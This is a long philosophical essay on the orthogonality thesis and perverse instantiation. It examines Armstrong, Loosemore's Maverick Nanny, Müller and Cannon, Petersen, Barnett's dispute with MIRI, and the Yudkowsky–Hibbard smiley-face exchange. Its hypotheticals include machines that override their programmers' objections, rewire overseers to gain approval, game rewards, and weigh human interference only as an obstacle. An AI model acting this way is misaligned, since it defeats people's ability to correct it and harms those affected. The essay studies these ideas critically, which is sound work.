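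The thesis predicts very little by itself. In the passage Grace quotes, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is close to what Bostrom says. Pinker uses the point to argue that superhumanly intelligent robots need not want to depose their masters, while Bostrom uses it to argue that they need not want anything we would recognise as worthwhile. Both conclusions are compatible with the thesis, because it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

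To predict what a particular machine will do, Bostrom uses other information. If its designers are competent, we can look at what they wanted it to pursue. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. If we know nothing about its final goal, we can still make predictions from instrumental convergence. He also says it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. This claim doesn't follow from the thesis, and it is more convincing for a goal that somebody types in than for one that a system acquires by training on human writing.

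### Logical, physical and practical possibility

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims only that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal.

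"Can exist" is ambiguous. A machine is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if it is also compatible with the laws of nature. It is possible by known methods if we could build it with current techniques. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) surveys many such distinctions, including the philosopher Paul Teller's notion of actual possibility, which is limited to what events up to a given time have not ruled out.

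People often rely on imagination to judge what is logically possible, but they can also imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, and there isn't one. So Danaher, whom *Superintelligence 9* quotes, is right to hesitate when he says that the paperclip maximiser seems logically consistent because we can imagine one, and then adds "can't we?" Armstrong has a better argument, which uses AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal someone plugs into it, and up to a finite constant no other agent does better. The definition specifies the goal separately from the ability to achieve it, so an agent can combine great ability with a silly goal without contradiction. But AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could ever run it.

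To argue for physical possibility, Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI that tries to design an AI for our world with the same goal as its own. If the designer could succeed, the AI is physically possible, even though the designer is not. Anyone who denies that an efficient machine with a certain goal could exist must also hold that this designer would fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such a mind. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He seems right for a goal as simple as smiles or paperclips, although he has shown only how much his opponent must accept and has not produced an example of such a machine.

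The outcomes in the stories are less speculative than the machines. Tetanus can lock a person's face in a grin, and surgeons already implant electrodes in people's brains.

Armstrong admits that he has no proof for agents that we could build. He does give reasons to think their range of goals is wide. In some designs, the goal is a separate component that programmers could swap for another. He also thinks that if any human ever had a goal, however bizarre, we could build an AI with the same goal. But he concludes only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. He says that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow target among all possible goals. The thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

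So the full smile story, in which a machine with one goal paralyses humanity, seems logically possible and very probably physically possible. The story itself gives us no reason to think that known methods could produce that machine. Known methods can certainly produce smaller examples. Anyone can write a few lines of code that read the table of four plans and print "paralysis", and DeepMind's researchers wrote a stacking reward that an agent could earn by flipping the block over. These cases show that a specification can reward the wrong thing, but neither involves a disaster.

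All three kinds of possibility are objective, meaning they concern how the world could be. Knuuttila and colleagues contrast them with epistemic possibility. Something is epistemically possible if what we know doesn't rule it out. This standard is much easier to meet, and it gets easier the less we know. They report philosopher of science John Norton's complaint that it lets people assert possibilities "where prudence would dictate silence". Bostrom advises staying worried about a goal even when nobody can find a perverse instantiation of it. This advice relies on epistemic possibility. It may be good advice, but it isn't backed by an existence proof, which would require a specific example.

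### When it helps to know that something is possible

Philosophers of science call an account of how a surprising event could happen a "how-possibly explanation". William Dray introduced the idea in 1957, with historians in mind. As Knuuttila and colleagues describe it, we may know that the Roman Empire fell and still wonder how that was possible. A how-possibly explanation makes the event less surprising without claiming to show that it had to happen. The smile story works similarly. It seems odd that a machine could ruin us by achieving exactly the goal we gave it, until someone points out a plan we had overlooked.

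Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, argues that such an exercise teaches us about the real world if it justifies a change in our confidence in some hypothesis. His best example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling scattered two sorts of token at random over a checkerboard. If more than half of a token's neighbours were of the other sort, it moved to a vacant square where fewer than half were. Eventually the tokens separated into clusters. Schelling didn't claim that the board represented a real neighbourhood or that people move house by this rule. But many people then believed that segregation required racist preferences, and the model showed that a mere preference not to be in the minority might produce it. Anyone who had been confident that racist preferences were necessary had reason to become less confident.

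How much people learn from a how-possibly explanation therefore depends on what they already believed. Armstrong names several writers who ought to find the paperclip maximiser surprising. One of them, Kornai, based work on AI morality on an argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Another, Waser, thought certain moral systems would attract any AI that began with some mild constraints. Readers who agree with either have something to learn if a paperclip maximiser is possible. Readers who already thought a badly chosen goal could end in disaster learn little from the smile story, and even less from the next story of the same type. They would learn more from an example that refutes a claim the smile story doesn't, such as the ten-paperclip agent.

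Just knowing that something is possible can also help with planning. Knuuttila and colleagues note that some epidemiologists deliberately model unlikely but dangerous outbreaks. A developer who has read about the paralysis plan can likewise look out for it, whatever its probability.

Showing that something is possible differs from explaining *how* it is possible. According to *How to Explain How-Possibly*, an explanation must also relieve an "imaginative frustration", so that the person who hears it can picture how the thing might come about. By this standard, Bostrom's cases do more than prove that bad optima exist, because readers can follow the machine's route through the motor cortex. But ease of imagining also made students rate Carter's chances higher, so it can distort judgments of probability.

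In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2016) is sceptical that we can learn about the world from minimal models, by which he means models with no similarity or other such link to anything real. He argues that those who claim we can have not explained which features of the models make this possible, and that they greatly overstate how much there is to learn. The same objection applies to a smile-maximiser that nobody has shown to resemble a real system.

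Whether the objection succeeds depends on how broad a claim the example is supposed to refute. The claim "any goal that sounds harmless is safe to maximise" covers imaginary maximisers, so an imaginary maximiser can refute it without resembling any real system. But an opponent may retreat to the narrower claim that any goal that sounds harmless is safe as a reward for the systems companies now train. A counterexample to that claim would have to be one of those systems.

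Grüne-Yanoff uses Forber's distinction between global and local how-possibly explanations. A global explanation concerns an idealised object and merely possible starting conditions, while a local one shows how actual conditions could produce a property of a real object. The smile story is global. To make it local, someone would have to start from a real reward and a real training method and describe a possible route from there to the failure. Even that would establish only a possible explanation, which is where Verreault-Julien, another philosopher of science, draws the line between how-possibly and how-actually explanations.

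An existence proof can come from a working system as well as from a story. *Learning from the existence of models* (Schlimm 2008) uses four cases from the history of psychology to illustrate how building a model can vindicate a hypothesis that people had dismissed as impossible on a priori grounds. Once the model exists, its description must be coherent. If a trained system games its reward in a laboratory, it refutes the claim that real training methods never lead to such behaviour, but researchers would need to examine many more systems to find out how often they do.

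## Whether a machine that understands an instruction could still pursue its letter

An existence proof fails if its example is impossible, and several critics think the smile-maximiser is impossible. A machine that can outwit all of humanity must understand people very well, yet in the story it responds to "Make us smile" in a way that any child could tell we didn't mean. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already complained in 2006 that a scenario of Yudkowsky's requires a machine to be both brilliant and dim. If this is a real contradiction, the smile goal still has a disastrous optimum, but no intelligent machine would pursue that optimum.

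### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore worked out the objection in most detail, in 2014. He calls his dopamine-drip machine, whose goal is to maximise human pleasure, the Maverick Nanny. His argument has five steps:

1. The Nanny is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Anything that intelligent knows its own reasoning is fallible.
3. The programmers tell the Nanny that they never meant the drip, and that so violent a conflict with their intentions is a sign of a design error.
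4. The Nanny goes ahead anyway, so it must treat its conclusion as beyond question.
5. No coherent intelligence could know that it is fallible and still treat its conclusions as beyond question, so the Nanny is impossible.

He says that in step 2 the machine would know that its more abstract concepts have blurry edges, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities may be wrong. It would also know that updates to its reasoning engine can affect its conclusions in unexpected ways, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, so the answer can depend on exactly where it stopped. He calls the attitude in step 4 the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and says the stories make sense only if the machine answers its programmers with "I don't care".

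He criticizes a type of design he calls Canonical Logical AI. It has symbols that each stand for something in the world, rules for combining them into statements with some degree of truth, and a goal system that scores every state of the world and tries to maximize the expected score. He contrasts this with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, keep adjusting to one another to satisfy many weak constraints. The system's goals would work the same way, so no single badly worded statement could ruin everything.

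Loosemore counted about seven billion intelligences of the swarm relaxation type, all of them people, and no working human-level machines of the logical type. This is a good reason not to call the Nanny's behaviour inevitable, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. Today's language models are also closer to the swarm type than to the logical type, since they are networks of artificial neurons that mostly have no clear meaning individually.

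Loosemore predicts that if somebody built the logical type, the machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rewrite itself as a swarm relaxation intelligence, so even the worst-designed machine would never become a Maverick Nanny. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he is more cautious and says that the machine would make itself "(probably) safer".

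The weak point is step 4. Suppose the Nanny gives the drip a 90% chance of producing 100 units of pleasure and a 10% chance of producing none, so the expected score is 90. Its next best plan, better medicine, is certain to produce 60. If the programmers point out that brains adapt to dopamine, the Nanny may cut its estimate of success to 50%. The drip now scores 50, and the Nanny switches to medicine. This machine takes its own fallibility seriously. But if the programmers say only that they never meant the drip, they have told it nothing about how much pleasure the drip would produce. The estimate stays at 90%, and so does the plan. (The protest might also warn the Nanny that someone will try to stop it, which is a different reason to hesitate.)

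A reader made this point in a reply to Loosemore's section *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*. According to the reader, Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs. It would still go ahead, because its programmers did not build it to want what they want. So it can say "I don't care" without claiming to be infallible.

The prediction about self-modification has the same gap. A pleasure-maximiser that finds a fault in its memory or arithmetic has a reason to fix it, because the repair will help it produce more pleasure. It has no such reason to start deferring to programmers who dislike its best plan, so if it rewrites itself, we should expect a Nanny that maximises pleasure more reliably.

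### Knowing what people meant

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. In the central passage, which *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes, Bensinger argues that programmers don't fully understand human values when they write an early AI's goal. The AI may later become intelligent enough to understand those values perfectly, but it still acts on the goal they wrote. They could add an instruction to switch to better values once it understands them, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and nothing in the machine would work out what they meant by it.

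A machine can learn what its programmers meant, just as it can learn the boiling point of water, but whether that knowledge affects its choices depends on how it was built. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, illustrates this with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

The reply works if the instruction has become the machine's goal. If the inventor of chess objected that he had never intended dull endgames, a chess program would go on playing them, and nobody would think it had misunderstood chess. But an instruction can also be evidence about a goal. When a customer asks a builder for "a bigger kitchen", the builder aims to give her what she wants and uses her words to help find out what that is.

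Suppose a second machine aims to satisfy its programmers and treats "maximise pleasure" as a clue. It considers two hypotheses about what they want, and scores its plans like this:

| Plan | They want pleasure by any means | They want pleasure from lives that people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | 100 | −200 |
| Better medicine | 60 | 60 |

At first the machine assigns a 90% probability to the hypothesis that the programmers want pleasure by any means, and 10% to the hypothesis that they want people to choose their own lives. The drip's expected score is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, which is higher than medicine's. Then the programmers object. If an objection is nine times as likely under the second hypothesis, the two hypotheses become equally probable. The drip's expected score falls to −50, and the machine picks medicine. The Nanny could make the same inference about its programmers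 and still choose the drip, because its score doesn't depend on what they want.

So Loosemore is right about a machine that treats instructions as evidence. Such a machine would be incoherent if it knew that everyone objected and carried on as if the objections had no bearing on its goal. But it doesn't follow that every intelligent machine treats instructions this way, and a single exception would be enough to make the existence claim true.

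Loosemore proposes building the better kind with checking code, a component that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine which maximises its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approve of everything. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire their brains before asking them. He thinks Yudkowsky has quietly added a rule that efficiency overrides everything else, and so designed the machine to fail.

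Both are right, but about different components. If approval is a quantity to maximise, rewiring the programmers is an effective way to increase it. But if the machine may not carry out *any* plan until the programmers approve, it needs their approval to rewire them, and they will refuse. This rule is safer, but somebody still has to define what counts as a plan, what the machine must disclose and which ways of persuading the programmers are fair. The remaining disagreement is about difficulty, and nobody is alleging a contradiction. Loosemore thinks a safe design would take only a trivial change in the machine's priorities, whereas Bensinger and Yudkowsky think it would be hard to get right.

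### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the objection a different form. They reduce the usual case for existential risk to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise refers to general intelligence, the kind people have but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis refers to instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end.

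They then try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with purely instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. Game-playing programs are already far better than us at finding good moves, but a chess program has no information about the world outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to look beyond the game and take into account, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem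 is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine able to widen its view like a general could also question whether its goal is worth having.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary super-program for the game of Go. In the usual stories, the program can think of winning by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing all humans, but it doesn't seem able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second.

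The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to protecting ecosystems will therefore judge the switch by how many paperclips it leads to, and keeping its current goal will usually lead to more.

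He gives an exception. A stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in sight, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing yields more paperclips and rewrites its own goal, so it has reflected on that goal and given it up only to get more paperclips.

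Häggström addresses the forbidden thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a proposition from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the Moon is. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games won, the answer is no, because the utility is exactly zero.

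This seems to me too tidy as a defence of the original list, which mixes two kinds of thought.

Müller and Cannon's list of forbidden thoughts also includes a factual one, that world domination may involve suffering. A good planner should be able to conclude this, and nothing in the usual stories implies otherwise. The relevant distinction is therefore between what will happen and what matters. This distinction is arbitrary only if what matters is also a fact, and one that motivates anyone who learns it.

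Häggström admits that this could be so. He had assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal, which he concedes makes part of his reply circular. The paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it holds, it might not save us, since the true morality could favour replacing humans with something that feels more pleasure.

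Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that people sometimes revise their goals. This shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but to rule out the smile-maximiser they would need to show that every sufficiently general intelligence does. They conclude by acknowledging that they may be wrong somewhere, and that a purely instrumental AI could still do great damage.

### Filling in a vague goal

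*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from the vagueness of most goals. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. It also leaves open whether ordinary paperclips count if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people, so that the paperclips can never clip anything. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat.

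Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal. The difficulty is that it needs a standard for getting the goal right, and that standard would then seem to be its real goal. Petersen's solution is coherence. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs, plans and other aims, somewhat as Scrooge discovers that he wants good cheer more than money. Petersen thinks that coherence can guide this search without being a goal itself.

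A coherent machine also has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, a future self differs little from a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen thinks this connection also extends back to the designers, who are the machine's predecessors in a single "teleological thread", Bostrom's phrase for a process that keeps its identity through its goals. To find out what its goal is, the machine will consider why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Because their purposes are connected to other people's, it will end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which he regards as ethical reasoning.

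The step from successors back to designers is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser has a good reason to keep its successors faithful to its goal, because they will make more paperclips, whereas deferring to its designers would mean fewer. Petersen could answer that the machine doesn't yet know what counts as a paperclip, so it can't count this as a loss. But then it must look to its designers for the missing details, and coherence alone doesn't require that, since a goal that includes 20-nanometre paperclips is as consistent as one that excludes them.

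A goal that is vague in English can be precise in code. A program that assigns a number to every outcome settles every borderline case, however badly. Petersen acknowledges that we would still be in serious trouble if someone specified a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and range of sizes, and a machine could become superintelligent with that goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because his argument needs so many plausible claims to all be true.

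### What language models changed

By 2023, anyone could talk to a machine that usually did what they meant. Barnett, who later co-wrote the complaint about parables, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than before. His argument rested on an explicit function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He did not claim that the researchers had expected AI to misunderstand human values. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, would give reasonable answers to anyone who asked.

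Barnett says that MIRI expected two difficulties, getting such a function and getting an AI to care about maximising it, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards removing one of them. He cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron until it floods the room. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". The first problem he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett also cites an Arbital article, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. It says that a function from a physical description of the universe to its true value would probably solve the whole problem of identifying values. Barnett similarly reads Bensinger's slogan as saying that the genie cares a great deal about the function it received and not at all about the intentions behind it.

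Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all rejected this history in the discussion under Barnett's essay. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it wants, and he drew the same distinction in his later note on the Outcome Pump essay. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which help a little but don't solve the main problem. Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Bensinger didn't think MIRI had ever treated a function that people could consult as an important part of the problem. Barnett answered that they were still replying to a claim he had not made, and asked Bensinger to explain the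 Arbital passage.

The older texts partly support both sides. MIRI's 2017 agenda says that an AI must both work out the intended goals and pursue them, which supports Yudkowsky and his colleagues. It also says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible if not impossible, which supports Barnett. But it then suggests that machines could learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats. So MIRI had not ruled out something like GPT-4's grasp of human judgements, though Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

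Bensinger's 2013 argument assumes that programmers must write the goal before any machine can understand it. But programmers can now consult a machine that grasps ordinary intentions while they are still designing a more powerful one. One participant in the discussion was unimpressed, because a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Another suggested a practical use, making systems think in text that people can read.

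A function that judges as well as an ordinary person may also not be good enough to maximise. Suppose it wrongly gives top marks to one terrible plan in a million. Someone who asks it about a hundred plans will almost certainly never see a mistake. A maximiser that searches ten million plans will find about ten, and may well choose one. The AI researcher David Krueger made the related point in the discussion that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has more opportunities to exploit the differences between its values and ours.

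A year later Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. Language models usually do what users mean, as well as understanding it, and they don't push the literal wording to an extreme. This is good evidence that those models don't behave like the genie. It doesn't show that they would behave as well with much more power, and Barnett didn't claim that alignment was easy. Another participant granted that current models care about our preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*, so that they still care when they optimise much harder.

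Language models also make it easier to describe a coherent example. Suppose a planner ranks plans by the number of smiles they produce, and uses a language model to predict how people will react. The model correctly predicts that the programmers would be horrified by paralysis. The planner uses this prediction only to estimate the chance that someone will interfere, and goes on ranking plans by smiles. This design contains no contradiction, and a competent programmer could build a toy version in an afternoon. But a company that wants a useful assistant has little reason to build it, because the company can train the language model itself to do what users mean. Whether the smile example is relevant to that company's product depends on what the training produces.

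## The smiley-face dispute between Yudkowsky and Hibbard

In 2001, Hibbard proposed a way to give superintelligent machines goals without writing them out, much as companies now do when they train language models on people's judgements. His long argument with Yudkowsky over the proposal produced one of the best-known examples of perverse instantiation, a galaxy covered in tiny smiley faces.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) doubted that laws could control superintelligent machines, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Engineers would start with "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that these find human happiness rewarding and unhappiness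 punishing. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and treat the predictions as values.

Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximised average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since this raises the average. The column therefore includes its own perverse instantiation. His remedy was to model the machine's values on the love of a mother, who cares about each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

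### Mannequins and smiley faces

In a mailing-list exchange in 2003, Yudkowsky objected that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine that valued happy faces and voices. Hibbard (2003) replied that only a crude stimulus-response loop would work like that. An intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked human happiness to a loving family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness to loneliness and drug addiction. He used himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but he never thinks of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

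This example doesn't quite support Hibbard. A recording would give him the sound, so if he doesn't want one, he must value something besides the sound. Hibbard explains this by saying that babies start with simple values, such as warmth and milk, which grow into a richer love for the mother as the child's mind develops. He expected the same to happen in any truly intelligent AI, but the human case shows only that it can happen.

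Three years later, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book Bostrom was editing. In it, he used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the example assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore, who makes a related charge in his argument about the Maverick Nanny, calls this machine the Smiley Tiling Berserker.

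But Hibbard's original design allows this combination. The recogniser is a fairly simple machine, and the engineers freeze what it has learned before they build a superintelligence around it. If the recogniser classifies smiley faces as happy faces, the superintelligence can know that they aren't human and still get its reward from them.

Hibbard made a better reply in an email on 5 June 2006. Once engineers can build a superintelligence, Hibbard (2006) wrote, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and tiny smiley faces won't fool it. This may well be right, but it is a forecast about engineering, so it gives us a reason to think the smiley-face outcome unlikely rather than contradictory.

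Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day with an argument about timing. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get to label one as "not a smile". By the time it can fill the galaxy with them, so many smiley faces far outweigh the trainers' frowns. He added that the AI "*is* the code", meaning there is no separate, sensible mind inside the machine that reads the goal and rejects it if it looks silly.

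A day later, Hibbard (2006) repudiated the hard-wiring. He pointed to a 2004 paper in which he had proposed that the machine keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward for this learning. Yudkowsky (2006) thought this had the same fault, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

### What the labels leave open

Yudkowsky's fullest reply is his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which starts from Hibbard's remark that a good recogniser could make distinctions that are trivial for humans. Yudkowsky agrees that any computer can tell a smiley face from a photograph of a person, because the two images have different pixels. Classifying them is a different task because someone has to decide which differences matter, and the pixels don't record that decision.

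He illustrates this with a small set of training data. The trainers label three smiles as positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative. Later the machine must classify eleven new items: one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. There are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, ways to sort these into positive and negative, and all are consistent with the original labels. We want the machine to label only the new smile as positive, but it could also label both molecular smiley faces as positive without contradicting its training data.

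The same arithmetic works for images in general. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, in this sense, is any rule that sorts every possible image into positive or negative, so there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> concepts, where *N* is the number of possible images.

Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain. After *m* different images, 2<sup>*N* − *m*</sup> concepts still fit the labels. Exactly half of these classify any given unseen image as positive, so a learner that treated them all as equally likely would have to guess on every new image, even after a billion examples. It would need a label for every possible image to identify the right concept.

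Real learners do much better than this because they favour some concepts over others, a preference computer scientists call an inductive bias. A learner biased towards simple shapes might settle on "two dark spots above an upward curve", which could fit all eleven training labels but would also accept a smiley face. A learner with a bias more like ours might settle on the smile of a living person.

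The number of concepts consistent with the labels proves that a learner needs some inductive bias, but not that the bias will be a bad one. Even though nearly all of those concepts are wrong, it doesn't follow that the machine will probably learn a wrong one. If it did, no program could learn to recognise cats. Counting arguments about goals face a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky avoids this inference in the essay, where he writes that the classification the AI chooses depends on how it performs induction.

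Hibbard had already answered this argument in an email on 15 June 2006 (Hibbard 2006). He pointed out that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do, provided that it is rewarded for agreeing with them when it learns classifications. The two men's positions are closer here than either seems to have noticed, since Yudkowsky had said that the machine needs extra information about how we want it to classify things, and Hibbard's condition is one way to supply it.

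Agreement can only help with cases that people have already thought about. Yudkowsky's best example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was disputed for years. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures. Modern training data includes writing about life support, but a superintelligence might create situations that nobody has written about.

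The smiley face is an intuition pump for the idea that whether something counts as a smile depends on what we want the category for. Someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint, but someone who wants a machine to make people happy wouldn't count her. The answer changes with the purpose, which the labels don't record.

### The tank detector

*Magical Categories* also includes a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

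Yudkowsky writes that the story "might or might not be fact", and that he never found an original source. The story is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions that differ on the decade, the army, the landscape and what the network actually detected. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the tanks were photographed on sunny days.

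The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles where someone described training a network to detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't say that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have been about a project by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. They used as many images as in some versions of the story, but they reported no such failure, and their processing removed overall brightness from the photographs. The Army then classified the final reports, so nobody could easily correct the rumour.

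*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recommends real examples instead and gives some good ones. In 2019 researchers found that an older type of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. A neural network trained on the same collection used the horses themselves, though it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. In a 2011 comparison, a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of images was right 57% of the time on that collection and 36% on another.

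These cases support the claim that a machine can learn the wrong concept from labels. They give less support to the claim that this usually ends in total failure. In the tank story, accuracy falls from perfect to worthless, but the car program had still learned a good deal about cars, even though it did worse when the photographs changed.

Even if the story were true, it would not show that the army's network was stupid. Yudkowsky imagines another team that trains a network on the same labeled photographs because it wants to sort sunny days from cloudy ones. If this network learned to detect tanks instead, the team would consider that network stupid.

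### A perfect smile detector

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that the result would be a disaster even if Hibbard's engineers built a machine that recognised as a smile exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. Like Bostrom's machine with the happy sponsor, it would seem to work while it was weak. Once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

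This separate argument doesn't depend on inductive bias, unfamiliar cases or the tank example. As in Bostrom's smile example, smiles are only a proxy, so better training on smiles can't help. Hibbard could reply that he wanted machines to recognise happiness, and that smiles were only evidence of it. To answer him, the argument has to hold for a better proxy.

Hibbard himself had supplied the better proxy in June 2006, when he complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a weak version of his proposal and listed six conditions for a stronger one. The machine would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keep relearning how. It would score dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it would never benefit from killing unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change how many people there were, and would give unhappiness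 more weight than happiness. It would also learn what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect one another's happiness.

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a flaw. By 2008 he was proposing that the machine should value people's "long-term life satisfaction". He now accepted that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. None of the six conditions prevents this, because a person altered to be content with very little is still alive, recognisably human and satisfied for life.

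Hibbard still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but called it "moot". After spending years improving his own goal specification, he concluded that its optimum was bad. His admission is better evidence than a critic's story because he had good reason to resist that conclusion, but it still rests on reasoning about a machine that nobody has built.

### Learned faces

Deep learning has made the part of the argument about labels look much weaker. Neural networks now learn complicated concepts from examples, and they rarely miss anything as important as whether a face belongs to a person. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this against Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine has all our values except boredom, so it might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

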